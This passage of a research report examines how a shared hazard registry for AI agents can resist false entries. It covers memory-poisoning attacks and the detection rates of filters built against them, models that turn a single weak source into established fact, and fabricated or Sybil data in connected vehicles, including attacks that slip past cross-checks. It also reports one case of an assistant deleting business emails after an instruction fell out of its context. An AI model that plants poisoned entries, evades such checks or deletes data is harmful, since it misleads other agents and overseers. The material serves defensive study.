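One defence is a detector that looks for planted commands before an agent stores anything. Dash and colleagues tested four such detectors. The best, PromptArmor, caught 68% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless inputs. It caught 84% of attacks with visible signs, such as commands, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary content. Retraining or adapting the detectors to memory poisoning helped little. DataFilter did worse than chance, flagging 23% of attacks and 53% of harmless inputs.

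A filter that wrongly rejects only 1% of good entries can still remove many more good entries than planted ones. Suppose agents submit 100,000 entries, of which 100 are planted and look like ordinary content. At PromptArmor's rates, the registry would stop about 43 of the planted entries and reject 999 good ones. Other agents may then miss the hazards that those good entries reported.

Torres and colleagues found an even larger gap. ChatGPT, which they used as the detector, recognised 85% of the attacks phrased as orders but 6% of those phrased as false facts or polite requests. They therefore built a defence, AM-Sentry, that screens entries based on what they could do and where they came from. One part controls what the agent may store and has three levels of strictness. The other screens stored entries again before the agent reads them.

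The strictest level let through an average of 15% of the planted content with the three larger models but 77% with Llama, apparently because the small model could not apply the detailed checklist. Adding the second screen lowered the attacks' overall success rate to below 12% for the larger models and to 20% for Llama. For comparison, A-MAC, an earlier filter that checks only whether a memory will be useful, let through 84% of the planted content.

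In tests, the stricter settings reduced the assistants' performance only slightly. Torres and colleagues simulated five days of office work and asked the assistants about meetings, contacts and deadlines, some of which had changed during the week. On most models using A-Mem, the stricter settings lowered the score for similarity between the assistant's answers and the correct ones by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The assistants chose the right tool about as often as before. However, the attackers did not know about the defence, and one who did might find ways around it.

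The filter's strictest level rejects any entry that scores below 0.6 for safety. It marks entries down for containing instructions and gives the lowest score to content that could change the agent's behaviour. But a hazard entry is meant to change its reader's behaviour, and "check every reply for an error message" is an instruction. A filter that works well for meeting times could therefore reject many of the warnings a hazard registry is meant to hold. Torres and colleagues would need to repeat their test with genuine warnings to find out how many.

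### Honest mistakes

Some agents report hazards that do not exist. GreyNoise's *The PoC Pollution Problem* (2025) describes a growing number of AI-written programs that supposedly demonstrate a security flaw but do not work. An engineer can spend hours trying to run one, and security rules based on it may flag legitimate traffic. A registry could catch many invented hazards by asking the reporting agent for a test that reproduces the problem.

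A wrong diagnosis is harder to catch because the failure is real. Suppose an agent's program cannot reach a server during a brief network outage. The outage ends before the agent finishes installing an older version of a library, and the program then works. The agent may record that the newer version is faulty, and its notes will seem to support the entry because they show a failure, a change and then a success. Dash and colleagues' ninth weakness has the same effect, since an agent that accepts every step completed without an error will keep steps that did nothing.

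Models also misread accurate reports. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) tested models from OpenAI, Google and Mistral on 350 genuine threat reports. The models' answers were inconsistent, and their stated confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. Current models are probably more accurate, but a registry should still check how often a writer's confidence is justified before relying on it.

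The best evidence on honest error concerns facts that are true in one setting but get reused in another. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that serve several users from one shared memory. In one case, a user of a hospital database asked for the most frequent laboratory tests and told the agent to include microbiology cultures for one dashboard. Nobody had written anything false, but the agent kept that definition and gave a wrong answer when another user asked the same question without the instruction.

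Yang, Li and colleagues designed 34 such local conventions and matched them with related requests that the agent, running GPT-4o, could handle correctly without the shared memory. Adding the convention to the memory changed the result in 57% to 71% of runs, depending on the dataset. The agent thus often applied one user's convention to another user's related request, but these rates do not measure how often the problem arises in ordinary use, because the researchers chose requests that each convention was likely to affect. In one hospital dataset, 98% of the resulting failures were wrong answers that looked normal, and in the rest the agent visibly failed to answer.

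They also tried a filter that removed local conventions from each record before storage. The share of changed results fell from 57% to 6% for Slack conversations, but only from 71% to 33% and from 60% to 41% for the two hospital datasets. The hospital records contained program code as well as text, and the code still applied conventions that the filter had deleted from the text. In Wilson's design for cq, an agent similarly removes company-specific details before an entry becomes public. Example code in the entry could still contain a local assumption that the agent removed from the text.

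The local condition is often the part of a hazard entry that readers need most. The entry "this library fails" may be false for most readers if the library fails only on Windows with version 3. Adding that condition makes the entry true for everyone. Yang, Li and colleagues suggest labelling each record with the user, task and scope it came from, and checking it again before another user relies on it. Version 0.3.1 of cq has no field for the environment, so writers have to put such conditions in the text. An agent that forgets turns a true observation into a false alarm for other readers.

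## What a source label proves and whether agents use it

Yang, Li and colleagues recommended labelling each shared record with its origin. Readers can rely on such a label only if nobody can forge it, and the usual protection is a digital signature.

### What a signature proves

To sign an entry, a writer needs two matching keys, a private one that it keeps secret and a public one that anyone can look up. Software combines the private key with the entry's text to produce the signature. A reader's software uses the public key to check that the signature fits the text, and the check fails if even one character has changed. A valid signature therefore proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this text, though that could be someone who stole the key. It doesn't show which company or vehicle owns the key, so a trusted body usually has to certify that, as happens in V2X.

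A false entry can have a valid signature. Suppose a coding agent reads in a forum that Stripe loses payments and publishes the claim as its own finding. The signature shows which agent published the entry and that it hasn't been altered, but readers cannot tell that the agent never saw Stripe lose a payment. If four agents from other companies read the same post and do the same, the registry will hold five signed entries from five real companies, all based on one anonymous post.

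A label that names the writer would be different on each of those five entries, so it wouldn't show that they all trace back to the same forum post. Showing that would take a label that records the chain of sources behind the claim. Version 0.3.1 of cq has only an optional identifier for the writer.

Writers could also sign the chain by listing their sources in the signed text. Nobody could then alter the list unnoticed, but a writer could still leave a source out. Even an honest and complete chain does not show how much weight a report deserves. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, points out that an authenticated record of shared origins shows that two reports are connected, but not how strongly their errors are linked.

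### Five reports or five copies

Suppose a reader initially gives a hazard a 1% chance of being real, so the odds are 1 to 99. Each report is three times as likely to appear if the hazard is real as if it isn't, so one report multiplies the odds by 3. Five independent reports multiply them by 3 five times:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{1}{99} \times 3^5 = \frac{243}{99} \approx 2.45$$

That gives a probability of about 71%. If four of the five reports are copies of the first, the odds should be multiplied only once, which makes them 3 to 99 and the probability about 3%.

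This difference can change what the reader should do. If the hazard would waste 100 minutes and the precaution takes 20, the precaution is worth taking when the hazard's probability is above 20%. Only the five independent reports justify it, not the five copies. A one-minute check would be worth adding in both cases. cq's confidence score can't help the reader choose, because it counts copied and independent confirmations the same way.

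Many real reports fall between these extremes. Two agents might test the same faulty server at different times, so that only some of their errors are shared. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated what three agreeing reports from one source are worth when each report is right 65% of the time. The table gives their results, including the final probability of a claim that starts at 50%.

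| Correlation between the reports' errors | Equivalent number of independent reports | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 (exact copies) | 1 | 65% |

Wilson's plan to count contributing organisations is therefore only a rough substitute for knowing the chain of sources behind each report. It undercounts the evidence when three agents at one company each run their own test, and it counts a single forum post three times when agents at three companies have all read it.

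Repeated reports from the same model also provide less evidence than they seem to. Bara had language-model agents read invented documents and report a quantity, then combined the reports as if they were independent. With one report, the stated range of uncertainty contained the true value 94% of the time. With 32 reports on the same document, the range was much too narrow and contained the true value only 26% of the time. The problem disappeared when the reports came from 16 separate documents.

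Some of the agents' errors were misreadings, and these had a correlation of about 0.72 when the agents read the same document. Under a standard formula, $k$ readings whose errors have correlation $\rho$ are equivalent to $k/(1+(k-1)\rho)$ independent readings. At 0.72, 32 readings remove misreadings about as well as 1.4 independent ones would. Having ten copies of one model review a registry entry would therefore help little more than having one copy review it.

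### Detecting copies without a label

Database researchers studied this problem on the web long before it arose among agents. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) gives an example of five sources that list the employers of five researchers. The first source is right about all five people. The fourth and fifth copied most of their data from the third, so its mistakes get three votes each, and a majority vote gives the wrong employer for three of the five people.

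Their method detects copying from shared mistakes. Accurate sources often agree on the right answer without copying, but independent sources rarely make the same mistake because there are many possible wrong answers. With the settings from their test on real data, each shared true value multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2, and each shared false value multiplies them by about 400. Each disagreement divides the odds by 5. Since this calculation depends on which values are false, the method starts with a guess, gives less weight to the votes of likely copiers, and repeats until the answers stop changing.

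Dong and colleagues compared majority voting with methods that accounted for copying between stores, using author lists from 877 online bookstores. They checked the results against the covers of 100 books. Majority voting got 71% of the lists right, while the methods that accounted for copying got 83% to 89%.

The method would be harder to use in a hazard registry because it needs sources that report on many of the same things. Even among the bookstores, fewer than 1% of pairs had ten or more books in common, and most agents would write about far fewer hazards than that. Attackers can also disguise their copying. In a simulation with 25 other sources, 1,000 attackers that all copied one leader could not overturn any true values, but six attackers could when they copied only half of their values and chose the rest at random.

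Comparing the wording of reports can't replace a source label, because text alone generally doesn't show whether one report confirms another or copies it. Bara varied how alike the reports looked and how many separate documents they came from. A tool that grouped similar reports found 1.4 more groups on average when the reports looked different, but quadrupling the number of documents changed its count by only 0.04. Two agents that see the same fault may describe it in the same words, and one agent can paraphrase a single forum post in ten ways.

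This causes trouble for registries that require two independent sources. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested different rules for admitting claims to a store that teams of six agents shared over six rounds. Rules that merged near-duplicates and then required two sources admitted 12% to 31% of false claims, but only 5% to 13% of true ones. A reworded copy could pass as a second source. A true claim with only one observer could not qualify, so the same rules would keep out the first report of any new hazard.

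### LaunderBench

A recorded chain would remove the need to guess if agents take it into account. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested whether they do, using twelve models and questions about invented subjects so that no model could already know the answers. One question asks for the melting point of "Karneth bronze". Four pages give 924 °C as a well-established figure, but each cites the same blog, whose author melts scrap in a garage and admits to having no data. A model reads all five pages, including their citations, then answers the question and describes how well established the answer is.

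Jiao, Liao and Sun built 100 such weak-origin cases. They call it laundering when a model presents one of these claims as established fact. They also built 96 matched controls, in which the same claim rests on at least two independent primary records, such as a laboratory report and a certified register. Without the controls, a model could score perfectly by doubting every claim.

A second test isolated the effect of the citation links. Jiao and colleagues wrote 100 sets of pages in the same neutral style and made two versions of each. The versions differed only in where two citations pointed, which made the claim rest on one origin in the first version and two in the second. The table shows how often each model presented the claim as established.

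| Model | Weak-origin cases | Matched controls | Neutral pages, one origin | Neutral pages, two origins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70% | 100% | 72% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B | 53% | 97% | 76% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 100% | 98% | 98% |
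| o3 | 5% | 100% | 12% | 71% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 100% | 68% | 75% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% | 4% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 79% | 53% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 92% | 0% | 50% |

In the first test, seven models laundered between 29% and 96% of the weak claims. The other five laundered 5% or fewer while still accepting most of the sound ones. The commercial models stayed in the same two groups when other models wrote the cases, but the five that laundered most did so less often. They averaged 67% on the original cases, which Claude Opus wrote, 31% on a smaller set by o3, and 39% on another smaller set by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The exact percentages are therefore poor predictions of how often a model would launder claims in ordinary use.

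Results were worse on the neutral pages. Only GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.8 in the panel changed their answers decisively when the links changed, though Gemini 3.1 Pro also did so in a separate run. Haiku and Sonnet scored almost perfectly in the first test, but here they accepted most claims with only one origin. They seem to have resisted the blog because its author admitted to guessing. When Jiao and colleagues added a similar admission to the neutral pages, no model accepted more than 4% of the claims, even with two origins.

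The neutral pages are probably the better guide to a registry, because an agent that turned the blogger's hunch into a short structured entry would likely lose the hesitant tone. Readers would then have only the links to go by.

Jiao and colleagues collected the answers in June and July 2026, so the test does not cover newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Many cheap agents may still run on models like those in the upper half of the table.

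### Identifying a weak source and acting on it

Models can often identify a weak source and still present its claim as established. When Jiao and colleagues asked GPT-4o to classify the sourcing, it marked 97 of the 100 weak-origin cases correctly, yet it had presented 72 of the same claims as established in its ordinary answers. Among the six models that did this most, 79% of the answers that presented weak claims as established cited agreement between several sources, treating the number of pages as evidence.

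More information about the chain did not necessarily help. In 30 of the cases, GPT-4o-mini laundered 22 claims when given a complete list of which page cited which. It laundered 6 when given a list of the origins, and none when told the type of source outright.

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, found a similar gap with labels about past accuracy. They gave models two sources that disagreed, one of which had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. They then swapped the two records and measured how much the models' choices changed. Qwen3.8-27B identified the source with the better record 99.5% of the time, but the swap had no effect on its choices. GPT-6 Sol identified that source every time and always switched to it. Switching was the sensible response, since nothing else separated the two sources.

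They also tried to close the gap in three Qwen models. Restating the facts just before the decision raised the effect of the swap from 1 percentage point to 26 in Qwen3.5-27B, and from 5 to 14 in Qwen3.6-27B. Arranging the same facts as a structured record added little, but adding a general rule for weighing evidence to that record raised the effect to about 65 points in both models. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B hardly responded to the records, although the rule did make it more sensitive to whether reports shared an origin. Adding a source field to a registry may therefore help little unless readers are also told how to use it.

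The newest evidence is more encouraging for the strongest models. In October 2026, Shao and colleagues gave four models sets of six reports from two sources and told them exactly how reliable the reports were and how their errors were related. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighted the reports almost perfectly. At a correlation of 0.3, where three agreeing reports carry as much evidence as 1.702 independent ones, their answers implied 1.700 and 1.702. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave too much weight to agreement, counting three exact copies as 2.9 reports. GPT-6 Luna mostly stayed close to the starting probability.

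An instruction to count each source once made Haiku 5.5 more accurate when the reports were exact copies, but less accurate when reports from one source had independent errors. In the independent case, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction every time and became less accurate because it made them discard good evidence. Their error, measured as the squared distance from the correct probability, rose by 0.044 for both. A registry's instructions should therefore tell readers to discount copies, without telling them to ignore every additional report from the same organisation.

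These four models had exact figures that no registry could supply. Their results suggest that the best current models can use a good label, but don't suggest that they would work out the chain themselves from ordinary entries.

### A verdict that travels with the entry

Jiao and colleagues propose having one capable model make the judgement once. It reads the pages and fills in a short record with a fixed field for the type of sourcing: independent primary sources, a single unverified origin, circular reporting or unknown. Later models receive this record and a short briefing, but not the pages.

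They tested the idea with the four OpenAI models that laundered most: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. With records from Claude Opus 4.8, these models accepted none of 400 weak claims and all 384 sound ones. The much cheaper gpt-5-mini also classified every weak case correctly, and with its records the models again accepted no weak claims. The outcome also stayed the same when software wrote the field as a fixed English sentence. When Opus wrote a free-form warning instead, the models still rejected every weak claim but accepted only 344 of the 384 sound ones, because Opus sometimes added extra doubts.

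The method suits a registry, where one entry may have thousands of readers. At July 2026 prices, a record from Opus cost about 1.1 cents and one from gpt-5-mini about 0.14 cents. Each later answer by GPT-4o-mini cost less than 0.01 cents.

But readers follow a wrong label as reliably as a correct one. When Jiao and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to fill in the field, it labelled 41 of the 100 weak cases as independently sourced. The four reading models then accepted 159 of the 164 claims with a wrong label and none of the 236 with a correct one. One mistake in the record therefore misleads nearly all the readers, which might have disagreed with one another if the field had been absent.

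It therefore matters who fills in the field, because an attacker who labels its own entries can claim independent sources. Li and colleagues tested a rule that admitted fresh claims to a shared store only if they carried an authoritative source type and nothing contradicted them. Agents that later answered from the store gave the false answer 6% to 9% of the time, compared with 22% to 47% under the other rules that still let them answer. But the rule relies on the declared type, so a false claim with an authoritative label can pass. No rule without privileged knowledge of the true chain consistently rejected exact copies, paraphrases and paraphrases with an authoritative label.

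The rule also blocked useful claims. Agents gave the right answer in 90% of cases in two kinds of scenario that supplied an authoritative source, but never in a third kind, where interpreting one agent's report required a background fact from another. Many hazard reports come from agents with no official standing, so a strict rule like this could exclude much of the information a registry is meant to collect.

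The test by Jiao and colleagues leaves out some other difficulties. Each record covered one claim, and no attacker tried to mislead the model that made the judgement. The four options also did not cover the case of one genuine source that others repeat, so Jiao and colleagues have since added the number of independent sources to the record. That case would be common in a registry, where one agent might find a real fault and twenty others pass on the warning. Most importantly, every page in the test listed its citations. If an agent does not record that it got its claim from a forum, the judging model has no link to follow.

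### How labels get lost

Agents often lose the label when they summarise. Jiao and colleagues had GPT-4o write a short briefing on each weak-origin case and then answer from the briefing alone. It presented 76 of the 100 claims as established. When its own source label was attached to the same briefing, it did so for three claims, the only ones it had labelled wrongly.

The loss gets worse when a search returns only pages that repeat the claim. In a small pilot with 30 cases, GPT-4o-mini laundered no claims when every page kept the original warning that the claim was uncertain, and 2 when only the original page kept it. When the search missed the original page, GPT-4o-mini laundered 23 and Claude Haiku 4.5 laundered 5. Jiao and colleagues also ran an automated research program on the cases, and its searches never retrieved the weak original source. Using GPT-4o-mini, the program presented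 all 30 claims as established.

The same thing has happened on the real web. Jiao and colleagues collected ten false claims that began as unsourced edits to Wikipedia and later appeared on other sites. In six cases, the Wikipedia article eventually cited one of the sites that had repeated the claim. One of the original edits carried a "citation needed" flag, which the sites repeating the claim left out.

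Registry entries pass through several steps of this kind. When an agent retrieves an entry, the text joins everything else in its context, where a model can lose track of which source a statement came from, as Dash and colleagues observed. The agent may later summarize that context, save part of the summary as a note and publish the note as a new entry. In Wilson's design, entries are also rewritten to remove company details before they become public. A label written into the text could disappear at any of these points, and the new entry would then look like a fresh observation. Software should therefore copy the source field from one record to the next, without asking a model to restate it.

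Important instructions can disappear in the same way. *LMLineage* (Hou, Geng and colleagues, 2026) cites a reported case in which an AI assistant deleted business emails after its software shortened the context and removed an instruction not to delete them. Nobody could determine afterwards what else the assistant had lost.

### Tools that track lineage

LMLineage is meant to recover the missing links between an agent's sentences and their sources. It runs alongside the agent and compares each sentence the agent writes with the documents it has read. It finds the passage in each document that is closest in meaning, then names the document with the best match as the source. It assigns a confidence to that match and attributes the remainder to the model's own knowledge. If the agent reuses the sentence, the label carries over. The tool doesn't need access to the model's internals, so it could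 in principle work with any agent that writes to a registry.

The tool's labels are not yet accurate enough to decide which reports are independent. Hou and colleagues tested it on answers to ten Chinese-language questions, using 63 to 70 sentences from each of three models. It correctly identified whether a sentence came from the user, the web or the model itself in 66% to 79% of cases. If a claim passed through three agents and the tool was right 75% of the time at each step, it would get the whole chain right only about 42% of the time, assuming independent errors. The tool also relies on similarity, so it may mislabel an agent's own observation as coming from the web if the agent has read a page that closely resembles it.

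Recording what happens as the agent works is more reliable than reconstructing it from the text. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on such records, distinguishes between sources that influence an agent's conclusion and sources that support it, which are easy to confuse in a log. For example, a false entry can make an agent replace a library, but it is no evidence that the library was faulty. The survey found no benchmark in its catalogue that tests the whole chain from source to conclusion, and few systems that report protecting their logs against tampering.

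A registry could still easily record whether an agent retrieved an entry before confirming it, because it can track which entries it sends to each agent. If the confirmation comes soon after the retrieval, the registry can treat it as a possible copy, but shouldn't discard it, since the agent may have read the warning and then seen the same failure. The registry could ask for evidence of that failure, such as the service's reply to a failed payment, and count the confirmation as independent only if the agent supplies it. An honest agent that only repeated the warning would have nothing to send, though a hostile one could invent a reply.

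## Checking a report against other observers on the road

An agent that invents a failure can also invent evidence for it, but it cannot control what other observers see. Checking reports against other observers is best studied in connected vehicles, because several cars often see the same stretch of road at the same time.

### Event warnings and object lists

European vehicles have two standard messages for warning one another about hazards. The Decentralized Environmental Notification Message (DENM), which is the more similar of the two to a registry entry, reports one event, such as black ice or a broken-down car. ETSI, the European standards body for telecommunications, specifies that the message gives the type of event, its position, when the sender detected it and how long it should last. The sender can later update or cancel the warning, and another car that reaches the spot and finds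 no ice can send a message negating the warning.

A Collective Perception Message (CPM) lists everything the sender's sensors currently detect, including pedestrians, animals and cars without radios. In the specification from ETSI (2023), the sender can also describe its sensors and the stretches of road they cover, so a receiver can tell an empty stretch from one the sender could not see. Several cars may list the same pedestrian, and ETSI expects that a receiver with enough independent lists may be able to identify manipulated data.

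To send either message, a car needs a certificate, signed by a trusted authority, that lists the kinds of message the car may send. Cars change pseudonyms from time to time, using a supply of short-term certificates, to make drivers harder to track. The certificate gives little information about the quality of the data. In the 2023 specification for CPMs, the field for detailed permissions holds only a version number, so a receiver cannot tell from it how far the sender's sensors reach.

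### When a car may issue a warning

Carmakers have agreed on triggering conditions, which are rules for when a car may send a DENM. The *Basic System Profile* of the CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium, an industry association, includes separate conditions for bad weather, traffic, stationary vehicles and other hazards. Under the consortium's *Triggering Conditions and Data Quality Stationary Vehicle Warning* (2026), a car that has stopped for no known reason may send a warning only if its hazard lights are on and a 30-second timer has run out.

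Other signs of an unusual stop shorten the wait. Selecting park, setting the parking brake and unfastening a seat belt each take 10 seconds off the timer, and an open door, boot or bonnet sets it to zero. Each sign must last three seconds before it counts. If a driver pulls over, switches on the hazard lights, selects park and sets the parking brake, the car may send its warning after 10 seconds, or after about three if the driver also opens a door.

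The warning includes a quality grade based on the same signs. The grade is 1 if the car's only evidence is the hazard lights and the elapsed time, 2 if it has a sign such as the parking brake, and 3 if it has a stronger one such as an open door. In cq, by contrast, every new entry starts with the same confidence, whatever evidence its writer has.

*Driving Trust, Interoperability and Progress of C-ITS for safety, ADAS & AD* argues that trust requires reliable content as well as security. Triggering conditions make content more reliable by stopping a car running its original software from reporting every pause at a kerb as a hazard. But someone who controls the car's computer can bypass them and send a hazard warning while the car is moving with its doors shut.

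### False data from a genuine car

ETSI's *Pre-standardization study on Misbehaviour Detection* (2020) states that certificates cannot prevent this attack. The false message comes from an enrolled car and carries a valid signature, so it passes every authentication check. *V2X Misbehavior and Collective Perception Service* (Ansari, Monteuuis and colleagues, 2021) calls such data "authenticated-but-wrong". The problem was still open in February 2025, when *Safety Treatment in V2X Applications Phase 2*, from the connected-car industry association 5GAA, found that nobody had thoroughly investigated what a car would need before it could trust another car's message enough to brake automatically.

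ETSI identifies three ways to test a DENM. A receiver can check the sender's behaviour, since a car that warns of a traffic jam ought to be near the jam and slowing down. It can compare the warning with data about the surroundings, such as local weather data for a report of fog. It can also check whether neighbouring cars report the same thing. The comparison with surroundings is weakest for rare events, which are often the ones drivers most need to hear about, and an attacker can pass the behaviour test by slowing down. Most of the experimental work has therefore gone into comparing observations from several cars.

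In *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023) measured how often one dishonest car could mislead another. They used simulated scenes from OPV2V, the collection also used to measure how much cars gain by sharing. Each scene had three to five connected cars, including one attacker and one victim. The attacker tried to make the victim detect a car that wasn't there or miss one that was, with 300 scenes for each goal. The table gives the success rates for three forms of sharing.

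| What the cars share | Fake object detected | Real object hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Raw laser measurements | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| Partly processed sensor data | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| Lists of detected objects | 98.7% | 0.3% |

The success rates for fakes are somewhat generous because any detected object that overlapped the chosen spot counted as a success. But the fakes also worked on real driving software. Zhang, Jin and colleagues recorded data from three cars in a mock town at the University of Michigan and replayed it through Baidu's Apollo system. A fake car made Apollo stop in the middle of a turn, and hiding a real one led to a collision in the replay.

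The last row of the table is the closest to a CPM and to a hazard registry. In that row, an attacker could almost always add an object to the shared list but almost never remove one, because the honest cars' lists still contained it. In a registry where agents can only add entries, it would likewise be easy to cause false alarms and hard to hide a real hazard. cq gives up some of the protection against hidden hazards by letting any reader's flag lower an entry's confidence, and so does a DENM that lets one car negate another's warning.

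### Comparing maps of free and occupied road

Zhang, Jin and colleagues also built a defence. Suppose car A is approaching a parked van, and a dishonest car, M, reports a stopped car 25 metres ahead of A, hidden behind the van. An oncoming car, B, can see that the spot is empty. The defence works as follows:

1. Each car divides the road around it into free, occupied and unknown areas. Its laser scanner finds objects on the road, and the car marks the ground they cover as occupied. The road between the scanner and the nearest object in each direction is free. Everything behind an object, or more than about 50 metres away, is unknown.
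2. The cars broadcast their maps, along with the speed of each object. A then moves the objects on the other maps to where they should be at the time of its own latest scan. If B's map is 50 milliseconds old, a car travelling at 15 metres per second has moved 75 centimetres since.
3. A looks for ground that one map marks as free and another as occupied. It ignores small conflicts, since the maps never fit perfectly, and raises an alert for larger ones. It then merges the maps and treats the disputed ground as unknown, unless its own map covers that ground. A trusts its own sensors over anyone else's.
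4. A compares the merged map with the objects that its driving software has detected from all the shared data. An object on free ground may be a fake. Occupied ground without a detected object may mean that someone has hidden one.

M can put anything on its own map. The table shows the outcome for different views of the spot where M reports the stopped car.

| A's map | B's map | M's map | Result |
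|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Free | Occupied | Alert at step 3, because B and M disagree |
| Unknown | Free | Unknown | Alert at step 4, because the reported car stands on free ground |
| Free | Unknown | Occupied | Alerts at steps 3 and 4, and A knows that M's map is wrong |
| Unknown | Unknown | Occupied | No alert |

The whole procedure took 92 milliseconds, just under the time between two laser scans. According to the paper's summary, it detected 91.5% of attacks with a false-positive rate of about 3%. The detailed results for each kind of attack are lower, from 81% to 84%, and are safer to plan with. Pedestrians were harder to check than cars, with a false-positive rate about 12 percentage points higher, because a person takes up so little ground that small errors in the maps look like contradictions.

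In the replays from the mock town, alerts came at least 1.5 seconds before the collision or hard braking. A car at 50 km/h covers 21 metres in that time. That is enough distance for a computer that brakes at once to stop the car, but a driver needs about 28 metres.

The victim's own sensors were enough to find most of the errors that the check caught. When the cars shared raw measurements, the check found 81% of fake objects with everyone's maps and 72% with the victim's map alone. For missing objects, the rates were 38% and 24%. These rates also count ordinary detection errors, many of them too far away for any map to cover. The attacks all took place within 30 metres of the victim, where its own sensors usually had a clear view. Other observers matter more in cases like the parked van, which are also when a car most needs shared data.

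### Small errors that pass the check

Step 3 has to ignore small conflicts, so an attacker can get small lies past it. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) tests attacks that leave a real car in the scene but shift its reported position by up to half a metre in each scan. An invented car 4.5 metres long and 2 metres wide covers 9 square metres of free road, while shifting a real car of that size half a metre sideways covers only 2.25 square metres that were free before. The map check ignored conflicts below about 2.7 square metres, so it would miss that shift.

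Half a metre matters because driving software tracks each car over time and predicts where it will go. Repeated small shifts in one direction look like movement. In the simulations, they added up to an error of about 1.4 metres in the tracked position, which put the predicted path off by roughly 3 to 5 metres, about the width of a lane. The victim's software therefore predicted that a car in the next lane would cut in front of the victim.

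The map check and two other existing defences caught 5% to 13% of these attacks at a false-positive rate of 5%. Flagging 5% of cars at random would also have caught 5%, so some of the defences were nearly useless here. The map check did better when the shifts ranged from half a metre to two metres, catching 47% to 73% in simulated scenes.

To see whether a wrong prediction would change how a car drives, Zhang, Zhang and Mao ran closed-loop simulations, in which the attacked car reacts to what it perceives and the scene changes accordingly. The attack caused unwarranted braking in nine of 12 simulations. In another ten, the attacker made an approaching car seem to move away, and the risk of collision rose in four.

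These figures probably overstate the danger in ordinary traffic. The closed-loop scenes had only two connected cars, the victim and the attacker, so no honest third car could contradict the false position. A larger test used recorded scenes in which the victim couldn't react. The attack brought the predicted gap below three metres, close enough to trigger emergency braking, in 19% to 50% of the simulated scenes but only 7% to 11% of the scenes from real roads.

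Some earlier defences failed because they compared the shared data as a whole, and the attack changed less than 0.04% of it. Zhang, Zhang and Mao's defence checks only the data around objects that could affect the car's next decision. It caught 58% to 84% of the attacks in simulated scenes and 49% to 53% in real ones, again at a false-positive rate of 5%. At that rate, a car that checked one honest neighbour ten times a second would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. Waiting for several alerts in a row would remove many of these, but would also use up time the car needs for braking.

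An attacker can also make the attack harder to detect by accepting a lower success rate. In tests on single scans, a weaker version of the attack still moved the detected car close to the intended position in 42% to 68% of simulated cases, and the new defence caught only 9% to 15% of those attempts. The results are good evidence that checks should focus on what affects the next decision, but they don't show that such checks would stop an attacker who knows about them.

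### When honest witnesses are missing or outnumbered

Cross-checking a report cannot work if no honest car sees the place it describes. In Zhang, Jin and colleagues' scenes, the honest cars' maps covered 99.9% of the area within 10 metres of the victim and 95.6% within 30 metres. Coverage would be lower on an empty road at night, or in a town where few cars have the equipment. Ansari and colleagues point out that the standards can make this worse by letting cars leave out objects that others have already reported when the radio channel is crowded. This saves capacity but removes the second report that a receiver would need for comparison.

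Even with enough witnesses, a contradiction doesn't show who is wrong. Ansari and colleagues describe an attacker who blinds an honest car's sensors from a distance. The car then fails to report objects that its neighbours can see, so it appears to be lying. An attacker can also force a car into an emergency mode just by causing a contradiction, if the car switches to that mode whenever its own sensors disagree with the messages it receives.

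A car that catches a false report may find it hard to convince anyone else. ETSI grades the evidence for messages in which a car broadcasts its own position and speed. If a message gives an impossible speed, or two successive positions are inconsistent, anyone can confirm the error by rechecking the sender's signed messages. If the message conflicts only with what the receiver's sensors saw, others have to trust the receiver, who could have invented the conflict. A car's own sensors are therefore its best protection against false reports, but they provide the weakest evidence when an authority has to decide whether to revoke a certificate.

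The most direct way to defeat a vote among witnesses is to create Sybil identities, which are many apparent participants that one party controls. A dishonest car that votes under four names can outvote three honest cars. The pseudonyms that protect drivers' privacy make this possible. ETSI warns that a single hacked car could use several of its pseudonyms at once to support a false warning or negate a true one. With CPMs, an attacker needs only one pseudonym to report many cars that don't exist, because a single message can list many objects.

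Google Maps estimates traffic from the movements of users' phones. For *Google Maps Hacks* (2020), the artist Simon Weckert pulled a handcart containing 99 phones slowly through Berlin, and the map showed traffic jams on nearly empty streets. A rule that admitted only genuine devices would not have stopped him, because all 99 phones were real. The sign of deception was that they all moved together.

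A receiver can measure the direction a radio signal comes from, and if four supposed cars all transmit from one spot, they are probably one car. Researchers have also proposed that roadside stations give each passing car a signed timestamp, so that identities with the same travel history would stand out. ETSI judged that this method fits neither current standards nor privacy rules. The privacy problem is that the timestamps would also reveal where honest drivers have been.

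### Testing a report without a shared road

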